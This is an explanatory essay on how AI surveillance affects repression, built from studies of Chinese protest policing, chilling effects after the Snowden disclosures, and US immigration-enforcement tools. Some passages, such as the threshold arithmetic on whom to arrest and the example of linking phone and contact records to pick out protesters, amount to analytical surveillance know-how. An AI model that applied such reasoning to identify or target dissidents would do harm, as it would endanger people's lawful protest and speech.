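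A rough tip is thus more useful to the police than ten arrests made without one. The police don't need to know anyone's exact threshold, so they can use AI's inferences about people even though these are often rough.

A crowd with one person at each threshold is unusually fragile, because removing any one person stops everyone with a higher threshold from joining. If there are instead 200 people, two at each threshold, no single arrest can prevent the others from joining. Two arrests can, but only if they remove both people with threshold 0, which two random arrests would do about once in 20,000 attempts. Police therefore depend more on knowing whom to arrest when the crowd is sturdier.

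The model treats every participant as equally influential and assumes that everyone can see the total turnout, although people often care more about what their friends do. Xu cites later modelling by the political scientist David Siegel that included social networks. Siegel still found that targeted repression prevented mobilisation better than random repression, especially when there was little repression of either kind.

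Granovetter's model also keeps thresholds fixed, but a real arrest might frighten people into waiting for a bigger crowd or anger them into joining sooner. If news of the arrest lowered everyone's threshold by one, the person who had been waiting for one companion would start the protest alone and everybody else would follow. Keeping the arrest secret would then help the police, as long as nobody was relying on the missing person for anything else.

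### Evidence from China on arrests and spending

Xu applies this logic to budgets. A ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly discontented people has to keep everyone reasonably satisfied, for example through welfare and public services. Once he can tell them apart, arresting the determined few is cheaper. Better surveillance should then lead to more arrests and less welfare.

Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, which pay for much of their own policing and welfare. The Golden Shield Project reached some counties earlier than others, so Xu could compare changes in spending and arrests in counties that had the system with changes over the same years in those that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if spending and arrests would have followed parallel trends in both groups without the system.

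Xu measured spending using budgets from 1994 to 2007. The early group consisted of counties in about 40 prefectures (the level of government above the county) whose police had won a ministry award for completing the project's first phase by 2005. These counties then spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison suggested they would have without the system. A second method, which controls for the previous year's spending, gave an increase of 3.6%. Xu treats the two estimates as upper and lower bounds.

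To measure arrests, Xu used 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission. The project's second phase put street cameras in 660 pilot counties in three waves. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, which is nearly a doubling because the average was 0.13. Across all 660 counties, that is about 63 more people a year. This is a small number for a country of China's size, but we would expect a small number if the government arrested only the people who matter most.

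Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the early group, though there was no clear effect on education. Xu estimates that the camera pilot areas had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and 4.7% lower grain output than they would otherwise have had. The pilots did not affect the number of welfare centres or school pupils.

The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on welfare. Before the last wave of cameras in 2012, arrests followed almost the same trend in that wave's pilot counties as in counties that never joined, and the result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. Grain output, by contrast, is an odd measure of a government's generosity, since harvests may have lagged because pilot counties were urbanising faster. The police award may also have gone to places where the police were already gaining influence. Xu argues that a budget squeeze cannot explain the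 welfare result, because the cuts were about 60% larger than the rise in security spending. That figure seems to include education, and without education the gap is about 40%.

Xu also couldn't observe how the police found the people they detained. Better information is the most likely explanation, but a camera programme may have had other effects. For example, local officials may have taken it as a sign that Beijing wanted more arrests. By 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that people may have learned to hide.

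### Evidence from China on face recognition and protest

Most of the technology in Xu's data was fairly simple, such as ID scanners and keyword searches. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied face recognition. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of police and other security agencies buying from face-recognition firms, drawn from a database of about 3 million government contracts.

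A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents, led a prefecture to sign roughly 0.7 more contracts for face recognition in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials were mostly reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

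It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the most troubled places buy the most face recognition, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using weather such as thunder and rain, which officials can't control and which partly determines whether a dispute turns into a protest on a given day. They used a statistical procedure to select the weather conditions that best predicted local unrest when there was also unrest elsewhere in the country, choosing from 18 measurements and their combinations. They then checked whether such weather had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures that already had more face recognition.

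One standard deviation more face recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. For cameras and face recognition measured in combination, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, perhaps because footage is of little use until someone can search it. Face recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result is less likely to merely reflect well-run local governments that readily adopt new technology.

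The method is ingenious, but there are still reasons to doubt the estimate. It is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions of the main test. Prefectures could not control the weather, but they chose how much to buy, and those that bought a lot may have differed in unmeasured ways. The unrest figures also depend on news reports, so a police force that keeps protests out of the news could look like one that prevents them. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which counts against this explanation because censors presumably treat the three differently. There seems to be no independent replication.

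Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who has written a book on Chinese surveillance, gives more credit to the people who carry out the surveillance than to AI. In an interview with Cheung (2024), he describes a strategy of "preventive repression", or repression before anything has happened, that relies on a labour-intensive network of domestic spying. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), likewise stresses neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. If these accounts are right, AI is useful partly because it helps direct these people to where they are needed.

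Neither Xu nor Beraja and colleagues measured what citizens knew about the surveillance. Protests may have become rarer because the police could identify organisers in advance, which would be a direct effect of information asymmetry. But people may also have stayed at home because they knew that cameras could now identify them. That would be a chilling effect, which does not depend on people being unaware of the surveillance.

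### Whether repression spoils the data

Some political scientists doubt that AI can do much about the dictator's dilemma, because it has to learn from data that the dictator's own methods have distorted. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace responded to the historian Yuval Harari, who had argued that machine learning could turn centralising information from a handicap of authoritarian regimes into an advantage. They wrote that officials falsify figures that their careers depend on, and that software trained on false figures will give false answers. They also expected biased software to do more damage under authoritarian rule, since few people could openly point out its mistakes.

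Farrell calls these "plausibility claims" and gives more weight to a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and obtained a model that a Chinese social media company had used to score how politically sensitive a post was. After years of censorship, Weibo users avoided saying dangerous things there, so AI trained on their posts had seen few examples of what it was supposed to catch. Adding more posts of the same kind barely improved its accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

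In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a 2025 conference paper, Yang reports that AI censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a ruler most needs it to work. Yang argues that neither better algorithms nor more computing power will solve the problem. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, he and a co-author point out that data from democracies can help authoritarian governments repress their own people, because it includes examples of the speech that domestic censorship removes.

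That last finding weakens the objection as a prediction about newer systems. General-purpose language models learn from text written in many countries, including plenty that Chinese censors would delete, so their training data may already include something like Yang's Twitter data. They would still have few examples of what frightened people in a particular city will say next month. Yang also tested how well AI recognises sensitive posts, which is a different task from identifying likely protest organisers.

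A government can keep its data more accurate by hiding its surveillance. Xu notes that repression may make people conceal their views and so leave the government worse informed in the long run, but that they will conceal less if they see less of the repression. The government could publicise a few arrests as a warning without revealing how it found the people. Citizens who think their chats are private would then keep speaking frankly in them, which would help the government learn their hidden traits.

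A ruler who hides surveillance gives up some of the obedience he could get by boasting about it. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call exaggerating what a system can see a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People who believe the bluff censor themselves, so the ruler gets obedience but worse data. He can try to combine hiding and boasting, but every warning he issues makes someone more careful.

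### Why behaviour is harder to fake than opinion

The most promising reply to the spoiled-data objection is that it concerns what people say, and a watcher can also use what they do. Praising the leader takes a few seconds, but it is much harder to stop travelling to work, paying rent, phoning one's sister or sleeping at home, all of which leave records. The petitioner who booked a train ticket to Beijing may have posted only patriotic songs for years, but the booking could still reveal the trip.

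Governments already use records of this kind. According to Barez and colleagues, the Chinese authorities in Xinjiang run a platform that combines data from cameras, wifi and police checkpoints and flags people by their patterns of behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a simpler case from Henan province in 2022, when customers of several rural banks could not withdraw their money and planned to protest. Officials reportedly turned the customers' Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. The officials only needed a list of people with a grievance, which they could get without inferring anyone's political opinions because nobody had thought to hide a bank account from them.

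People under surveillance can change their behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention protesters who wear masks, leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats, and argue that a model trained on last month's habits will keep falling behind. But people have to give something up to avoid surveillance, and the watcher may notice that they are avoiding it.

A clumsy attempt to hide can help the police once they can link records. Suppose 500 protesters in a city of a million people leave their phones at home, and 1% of everyone else does the same, as on any ordinary day. A search for people whose phones didn't move would find the 500 protesters and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 5% of the people it found would be protesters. Suppose also that half of the protesters had recently messaged a known organiser, compared with one in 200 of everyone else. A search for people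 with both characteristics would find 250 protesters and about 50 others, so about 83% would be protesters. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that being in touch with an organiser makes no difference to whether a non-protester leaves a phone at home.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps rulers identify people who are already on file. Because of the base-rate problem, they are much more sceptical about searching millions of ordinary citizens for a handful of future dissidents, such as the rare person who would start a protest alone. The problem matters less when the government starts with a list, such as a bank's customers or an organiser's contacts.

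A ruler can record what people do and still not know how they feel. A man who goes to work, pays his taxes and avoids known dissidents may be content, or he may be waiting for a crowd large enough to hide in. In November 2022, after almost three years of strict Covid controls, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper in protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a surveillance system built to identify individuals struggled with a mass response to a shared frustration. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the controls since the pandemic began, while police went on to detain some of the protesters. The authorities could find people who had protested, but they learned how many others were fed up only after the protests had started.

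## How people behave when they may be watched

Surveillance can change people's behaviour before anyone examines their records, but only if they know or suspect that somebody could be watching. When people avoid doing something lawful for this reason, it is called a chilling effect. For example, someone might stay away from a protest because a street camera could recognise her, even if the camera is broken.

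### What counts as a chilling effect

Surveillance also deters crime, which is usually its stated purpose. Slowing down for a speed camera is not a chilling effect, because speeding is illegal. But if the term covers only lawful conduct, it leaves out critics who fall silent in countries that outlaw criticism of the government, and a government could eliminate chilling effects under this definition by banning more conduct. It makes more sense to count the deterrence of any conduct that a fair legal system would allow.

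Self-censorship caused by surveillance can look like ordinary social conformity. A guest may keep an unpopular opinion to himself at dinner because his friends would disapprove, although nobody is recording him. If he tells his friends over dinner but won't put it in an email, surveillance may be the reason. Surveillance is the cause if he would speak once the monitoring stopped, with everyone's opinions unchanged.

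Legal scholars disagree about what people fear from surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) contrasts two accounts. In Frederick Schauer's, people fear prosecution and don't trust the legal system to recognise their innocence. Daniel Solove adds other risks, such as officials labelling someone a deviant or a leak exposing embarrassing facts. Penney (2022) proposed that chilling effects are a kind of conformity. If so, a person's motives won't reliably distinguish chilling effects from conformity, but researchers can still compare how people behave with and without surveillance.

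American courts have been sceptical of claims that surveillance harms people by deterring them from acting freely. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a subjective "chill" could not substitute for a specific harm. Surveys do little to settle whether surveillance changes behaviour, because people tend to report more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows. In one survey by the writers' organisation PEN America, 28% of writers said they had curtailed or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance.

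### The panopticon

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison, in the late 1780s. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, where blinds hide the inspector. He can't watch every cell at once, but the prisoners can't tell where he is looking, so they always have a reason to behave. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a model of how power works in schools, barracks and hospitals too. People who might be watched at any moment begin to supervise themselves, so the inspector can watch them much less.

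A simple calculation shows when this should succeed. Suppose an act is worth *b* to someone, getting into trouble would cost *c*, and the person believes that the chance of trouble is *p*. A person who weighs only these things will give up the act if

*p* × *c* > *b*.

If reading an article out of curiosity is worth 10 cents to someone, and getting in trouble for it would be as bad as losing $10,000, then believing the risk is just over one in 100,000 is enough to deter them. Surveillance should therefore deter idle reading more easily than a phone call to one's mother, which is worth more to most people.

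People's behavior depends on the risk they believe they face, which may differ from the real one. Secret surveillance that nobody suspects therefore has no chilling effect. Beliefs also change with experience. A prisoner who breaks a rule every night without punishment will eventually suspect that the tower is empty, so the inspector probably has to punish somebody occasionally.

### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

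On 6 June 2013, newspapers began reporting on documents Snowden had leaked, including details of PRISM, an NSA programme that collected data from large internet companies. Penney studied whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English-language articles, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks, by matching them to terrorism keywords published by the US Department of Homeland Security.

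He also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid such topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which is slightly on the unlikely side.

Penney then analysed monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 with an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

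views = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (months since the start) + *β*₂ × (0 before the event, 1 after) + *β*₃ × (months since the event) + error.

Here *β*₂ measures the sudden change in views and *β*₃ the change in their trend. If readers stay away briefly and then return, *β*₂ is negative and *β*₃ positive. If some leave for good and the rest carry on as before, *β*₂ is negative and *β*₃ is close to zero. If more and more readers leave, both are negative.

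For all 48 articles, monthly views fell suddenly by 995,085, about a third of the May total, and the trend did not change significantly. But views of the article on Hamas spiked enormously during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney excluded it, the sudden fall was 693,617 views, or about 24%, and monthly views went from rising by 41,421 each month to falling by 26,092. The evidence for a continuing decline therefore depends on whether that one article is excluded. Excluding it is reasonable, but the decline could not have lasted at that rate, because the other 47 articles would have had no views by about the middle of 2020.

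English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views in June 2013. To separate this from the effect of the disclosures, Penney compared the terrorism articles with articles on less alarming subjects, such as domestic security agencies. The size of the remaining gap depends on the comparison. The model in the last row of the table corrects for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's.

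| Comparison | Fall in terrorism articles | Fall in comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 terrorism articles and all of English Wikipedia | 24% | 15% | 9 points |
| 30 most sensitive articles and security agencies, outliers removed | 26% | 19% | 7 points |
| The same two groups, corrected for similarity between months | 25% | 7% | 18 points |

Neither fall among the security articles was statistically significant. The gap between the two groups is still a fairer estimate of the chilling effect than the full fall in the terrorism articles, because some readers would have left anyway.

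Penney gave evidence for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (Salzberg, 2019) argued that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013 and were falling in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing took place that April, and articles on subjects such as car bombs had a surge of readers. According to Salzberg, Penney replied that a break in June fitted the data better than one in neighbouring months. Salzberg objected that all these models allowed only one turning point, and that Penney had not adjusted for the dip in Wikipedia use in summer, when many students are out of school.

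Penney also counted only desktop views, a limitation that The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out in an otherwise favourable review. Salzberg estimated that mobile devices' share of all views grew from 12% to 32% during the study. That shift alone would have reduced desktop views by 23% if total reading had stayed constant. This gradual shift could explain much of the downward trend, but it can't easily explain a sudden fall in June, and it should also have affected the comparison articles.

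Salzberg then extended the data to 2018 and found no long-term decline. Views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their earlier level. However, he had to estimate the earlier mobile views, and terrorist attacks in Europe and the United States had attracted readers. He was arguing for one side, but his objection about April is serious. Penney's evidence that views fell immediately is reasonably good, though the size of the fall is uncertain. His evidence that the fall lasted is weak.

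If the fall was real, it also complicates the thesis that information asymmetry is a main pathway to harm. People learned more about the NSA from the disclosures, which should have reduced the asymmetry, but readers became more cautious. They still couldn't find out whether anyone had looked at what they read.

### What people search for and say

Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Other people had rated the terms for sensitivity, including whether a search might get someone into trouble with the government. Penney reports that searches for certain sensitive terms fell by 5% after June 2013. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called the change small but definite, and said the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words was a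 wild exaggeration.

The data in this study ended in December 2013, so they can't show whether people went back to their old habits after six months. Salzberg adds that the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant in a 2017 version of the paper that controlled for more variables. The agreement between the Google and Wikipedia studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both compare behaviour before and after the same month, and anything else that happened around then could have affected both.

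An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff ran one in January 2015 with 255 American adults. About half saw a notice, repeated three times, that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State and rated how willing they would be to like, share or comment on it, or to write their own post. They also gave their opinion of the airstrikes and guessed what most Americans thought.

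The reminder had no clear effect on average. It made people less willing to speak only if they believed that most Americans disagreed with them and thought surveillance was justified. Social Science Space's *Measuring the Damage Surveillance Does to Democracy* (2016) notes that the effect was almost absent among opponents of surveillance. This is surprising, since people who say they have nothing to hide might be expected to speak freely. Supporters may trust the government and care more about fitting in, or opponents may have already decided to defy it. Krueger had found in survey data from 2003 that people with minority opinions who believed the government was monitoring them were more politically active online, perhaps because activists are quicker to suspect surveillance.

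Random assignment is the main strength of Stoycheff's design, but the result depends on a combination of three conditions in a small sample. She also asked people whether surveillance was justified only after showing some of them the reminder, which may have influenced their answers. The lack of an average effect is hard to interpret too, because by a rough calculation a sample this size would usually be too small to detect a difference of less than about three-quarters of a point on the ten-point scale, or 16% of the average score. And the experiment measured what people said, a few minutes after the reminder, they would do about an imaginary post, so it can't show whether anyone stayed silent the following month.

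Americans who read about the NSA usually had little reason to expect a visit from the police. Fear of the state may be more immediate in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) conducted interviews for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*. They found consequences of surveillance that recurred across the interviews and so went beyond individual experience. A companion study of Zimbabwe, *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* by Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023), describes the effects there as diverse.

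Researchers can learn more from interviews than from page-view counts about how suspicion changes someone's friendships or work. But interviews can't show how common these changes are, and it is difficult to separate fear of surveillance from fear of the arrests that may follow it.

### Whether people get used to it

Ball thinks that after initial outrage over the Snowden disclosures, most people became indifferent. Cameras went up all over London, and life went on much as before. He concludes that people are mostly desensitised to surveillance. The search and Wikipedia studies are compatible with this, since neither provides good evidence of a change in behaviour that lasted for years.

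People who ignore surveillance may have stopped minding it, or they may have correctly noticed that hardly anybody was looking at the footage. When AI software begins to read everything, those who no longer mind will carry on as before, but those who were relying on nobody looking may become cautious as soon as people they know start getting into trouble over old messages.

Some of the people most affected may also be missing from the evidence. A group's membership records, for example, don't include would-be activists who never joined. Lichter and colleagues found lower trust where Stasi spies had been more concentrated, which suggests that some effects of surveillance can outlast the surveillance itself, even if people learn to live with it from day to day.

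A small average effect can sometimes matter a great deal. Suppose each of 100 potential protesters will join once a certain number of others have, with thresholds running from 0 to 99. If fear of cameras makes everyone wait for one more person, nobody is willing to start, and turnout falls from 100 to zero. A more determined crowd would take a larger effect to stop. By contrast, if 5% fewer people look up dirty bombs out of curiosity, the loss to society is probably slight.

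### What AI might change

Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) predicts that AI will make the chilling effect of surveillance much stronger, because it can examine the contents of communications, which used to require human analysts. It lists surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority as mechanisms that add to one another. The argument is plausible, but the article includes no measurements of how people respond to AI.

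The risk that people weigh is roughly the chance that someone records an act, times the chance that someone examines the record, times the chance that the examination leads to trouble. AI affects the second of these. Suppose the government records all online reading, analysts examine 1% of it, and one examined record in 10,000 causes trouble. The risk to a reader is then one in a million. If trouble would cost her $10,000, the expected cost of reading an article is 1 cent, so she reads one that is worth 10 cents to her. If AI examines everything and the other numbers stay the same, the expected cost rises to $1, ten times what the article is worth to her.

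The other numbers may change. If the police can still investigate only as many people as before, a hundred times more monitoring will produce more suspects but no more investigations, and the reader's risk will still be one in a million. AI would raise that risk only if it also automated punishment or helped the police handle more cases. The limit on investigations matters less if Solove is right that people also dislike being tracked and labelled, which can happen without an arrest. Some people may find being monitored by a machine less embarrassing than being monitored by a human, and those who already assumed that the NSA read everything have no reason to change their behaviour.

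Automated punishment could also reduce uncertainty. Schneier on Security describes hypothetical systems that detect littering or jaywalking and fine the offender immediately. People would quickly learn which acts led to fines and which didn't, much as drivers learn where the speed cameras are. Such a system would deter those offences very effectively, but it might discourage less of people's lawful behaviour than a system with secret rules would.

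The studies of the June 2013 disclosures can't isolate the effect of AI, because the disclosures concerned both collection and analysis. A better experiment would tell some people that a service stores their messages, others that employees read a small sample, and others that AI reads everything. It would record what they wrote for at least a year and vary whether they saw anyone suffer consequences. If 20% of people normally posted an unpopular opinion and AI monitoring reduced this to 19%, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

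Cities could provide similar evidence if they publicly added AI to existing cameras at different times. Since the cameras would already be there, a change in attendance at lawful protests after each announcement would be easier to attribute to AI. If attendance recovered within a few months even though the police were using the system, people would probably have got used to it. If it recovered only where nothing happened to protesters, people would more likely have decided that nobody was acting on the footage.

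## How risks from surveillance differ from risks of physical force

Fear of cameras can keep someone away from a protest, as jail can, but without anyone touching them. Physical force means killing, injuring or confining people, or threatening to do so. Governments usually combine it with surveillance, but surveillance is more than the first stage of force, because the two differ in who notices them, how much they cost and how many people have to help carry them out.

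### Where the two differ

| Dimension | Surveillance | Physical force |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility to the victim | Often none, even years later | Nearly always obvious |
| Timing | Can reveal a plan long before anyone acts on it | Usually follows an act, unless someone has already revealed the plan |
| Cost per additional person | Close to zero once the records and software exist | Another arrest, cell or weapon |
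| Reach into the past | Covers whatever somebody recorded | None |
| Reversibility | The watching can stop, but copies and memories remain | Prisoners can go free, but death is final |
| Attribution | Victims can rarely trace a refusal or a leak to the watcher | Injuries, witnesses and weapons usually point to someone |
| People who must cooperate | A few engineers and analysts | Many officers, soldiers and guards, unless machines replace them |

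There are exceptions to most of this. A poisoner can leave the cause of death in doubt, and a signposted speed camera hides nothing.

Surveillance takes far less effort per person than physical force. In early 2026 the US government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites the city of Minneapolis's estimate that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, or at most about two per agent. By late May, investigators at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had received about 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department, according to Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*. Copying a voter's record affects the voter far less than an arrest would, but the government could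 copy another million records much more easily than it could make another million arrests.

How far back a government can look depends on how long it keeps its records. ICE agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan faces in the street. Citing an internal government document, the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2025) reports that ICE keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens. A scan from 2026 could therefore still be on file after four more presidential elections. The government could choose to keep the data for less time. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) says it discards citizens' photographs within 12 hours of verifying their identity, although it keeps noncitizens' photographs for up to 75 years, according to Biometric Update's *CBP adds mobile facial verification for departures across the US–Mexico border*.

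Force, like surveillance, can be hard to attribute, at least to a particular officer. After immigration agents' tactics came under scrutiny, including fatal shootings of two US citizens in Minneapolis, Congress's watchdog agency recommended that ICE's body cameras switch on automatically. ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, refused, citing privacy concerns that included the risk of recording informants or bystanders engaged in free speech (Singh and Cooke 2026, *US rejects recommendation for ICE body cams to be automatically activated*). Investigators may struggle to establish what happened in such a shooting, but they know it needs investigating, whereas someone whom an official has quietly added to a list may never think to ask whether they are on it.

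### A state without police and a state without knowledge

A state that could see every message, payment and movement in the country, but had no police, soldiers or anyone else to use force on its behalf, could still blackmail people with secrets. If a legislature of 100 members were about to vote 55 to 45 against the government, and one in five members would change their vote to protect a secret, about 11 of the government's 55 opponents would be open to blackmail. The government would need only six of them to change sides. But if a million people marched on the palace and blackmail kept one in five of them away, 800,000 would still arrive.

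This state would therefore have much more power over institutions where a few people make the decisions than over crowds. It could also refuse pensions and licences, outbid rivals whose plans it had read, and publish an enemy's address in the hope that an angry neighbour would attack them. But it could do little to someone who had nothing to hide and wanted nothing from it, and it couldn't even collect taxes from a shopkeeper who kept cash and refused to pay.

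A state could have unlimited armed drones that hit any target it chose, but no idea who its opponents were. It could destroy a city, guard its own buildings, or enforce any rule whose violation is visible from the air, such as a curfew. It would have much more trouble with six people plotting in a kitchen.

Random killing wouldn't necessarily frighten the plotters into giving up. Suppose a person's chance of being killed is *q*₁ if she joins the plot and *q*₀ if she doesn't, and that *c* is how bad she considers death to be. The state's threat gives her a reason to stay out worth

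(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *c*.

Suppose a state uses drones to kill 1% of the population at random, and a citizen is deciding whether to join a plot against it. The killings raise her chance of dying by the same amount whether she joins or stays out, so they don't deter her from joining. She may even join because the plotters offer some protection. To deter her, the state has to make joining more dangerous than staying out, which requires knowing who joined.

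Research on civil wars gives this reasoning some support. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence tends to be counterproductive and that selective violence depends on information, which armed groups usually get from local civilians. But in 2009 Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages it had not shelled, and found about 24% fewer insurgent attacks from the shelled villages afterwards. The shelling may have disrupted the insurgents' supplies or led residents to press them to leave. Indiscriminate force can therefore reduce insurgent attacks in some conditions, though it does terrible harm to people who had done nothing.

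A government that has either surveillance or physical force can use it to get some of the other, so neither imaginary state would stay as it was for long. The drone state could threaten to flatten a town unless its residents named the plotters, although frightened people might name innocent people. The all-seeing state could blackmail a neighbouring country's general into lending it troops.

### Whether surveillance does harm by itself

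The argument that surveillance is a separate source of risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A watcher who knows enough about people or institutions can harm them, or change what they do, without using or threatening force.
2. AI makes this knowledge cheaper even where force costs as much as before.
3. Limits on force, such as rules about when police may shoot, do not stop a watcher from gaining or using such knowledge.
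4. Therefore, a society could keep force under control and still suffer serious harm from surveillance.

The falling cost of reading text and footage supports the second premise. The third premise has exceptions, since a law that keeps police out of homes also keeps them away from the papers inside. But an agency can buy location data without entering anyone's home.

Sceptics will dispute the first premise. They can say that knowing a man is a dissident does nothing to him until somebody arrests him or he fears that somebody will. A travel blacklist works because guards at the station enforce it. Even a bank's refusal to pay out relies on force, because the police would come if the customer tried to take the money. On this view, a society that properly controls its police and army has little to fear from what they know.

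Surveillance can give someone control over a person without physical force, because the information it uncovers can be used for blackmail. In November 1964 the FBI sent the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter and a recording made with microphones hidden in his hotel rooms. The letter threatened to expose his private life, and King understood it as a demand that he kill himself. Exposure would have hurt him through the reactions of his family and supporters. King carried on, so the FBI did not gain control over him, but many people with less courage or more to lose would have given in.

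Exclusion can also be a substitute for force. A 1976 directive set out how Stasi officers should use *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", against opponents. Officers spread rumours based on what they knew about a person's private life, arranged failures at work and set friends against each other. The Stasi did this partly because arrests would have damaged East Germany's reputation abroad, and victims often couldn't tell whether anyone was behind their misfortunes. Officers had the state's prisons and border guards behind them whether or not they knew about a man's affair, but knowing about it allowed them to do him additional harm.

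The objection is stronger for pre-emption. Chinese police need an officer at the station to stop a petitioner from reaching Beijing, although one officer acting early may do what would later take a hundred. A government that learns of a protest in time can also pre-empt it peacefully, by booking the square for a concert, offering the organiser a job or announcing a small concession on the morning of the march. The marchers may never learn that anyone had read their messages.

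The disagreement is partly about what it means to call surveillance a separate risk from force. The objection is right that surveillance could not do all of its damage in a world without force, because a regime that could never arrest anyone would probably not survive a determined crowd. But the cases of blackmail and exclusion show that knowing more about people does more harm even when the amount of force stays the same. This weaker claim is the one that matters for policy, because it implies that controlling weapons and police will not be enough to prevent the harm.

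### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration agents have used surveillance tools to decide where to go, whom to stop and whether to make an arrest. One of the two tools that have received the most attention is ELITE, a map of possible targets made by the data-analysis company Palantir. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), by a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, cites reporting that ELITE opens a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for their current address. La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the user guide lists about a dozen kinds of sources, including criminal records, immigration files and court judgments, and that the data covers citizens as well as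 immigrants.

The Mobile Fortify app compares a face or fingerprints with government records. ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop's report on the DHS inventory of AI tools. Illinois and Chicago sued the government in January 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*, they say in their complaint that the app searches CBP's system for verifying travellers, Border Patrol's enforcement databases and a DHS database of fingerprints and faces. The lawsuit puts the number of scans at more than 100,000, according to the Greek news site Dnews.

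A court case in Oregon gives the most detailed account of how agents combined the two tools. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes an operation in the town of Woodburn in late 2025:

1. ICE's Portland office directed a team to an apartment complex. An officer called it "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an "immigration nexus".
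2. Agents read out licence plates at random, and a colleague checked them against a database.
3. They saw a man get into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving.
4. In the course of the arrests, an officer photographed the woman who became the lead plaintiff and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. It returned a "similar person", and he wasn't sure that it was her. A second picture returned somebody else.

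An immigration nexus could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, so it could apply to someone who came lawfully and later became a citizen. According to testimony that the judge highlighted, ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". Another agent said that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A target like this gives agents a reason to act on a doubtful match.

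On 27 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction, finding that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without warrants because agents had not properly assessed whether each person was likely to escape before a warrant could be obtained. The government's lawyers said a January memo already required agents to make and record that assessment every time. Kasubhai suggested that agents had not been following the memo's requirements in practice. His ruling is provisional and concerns the arrests more than the software.

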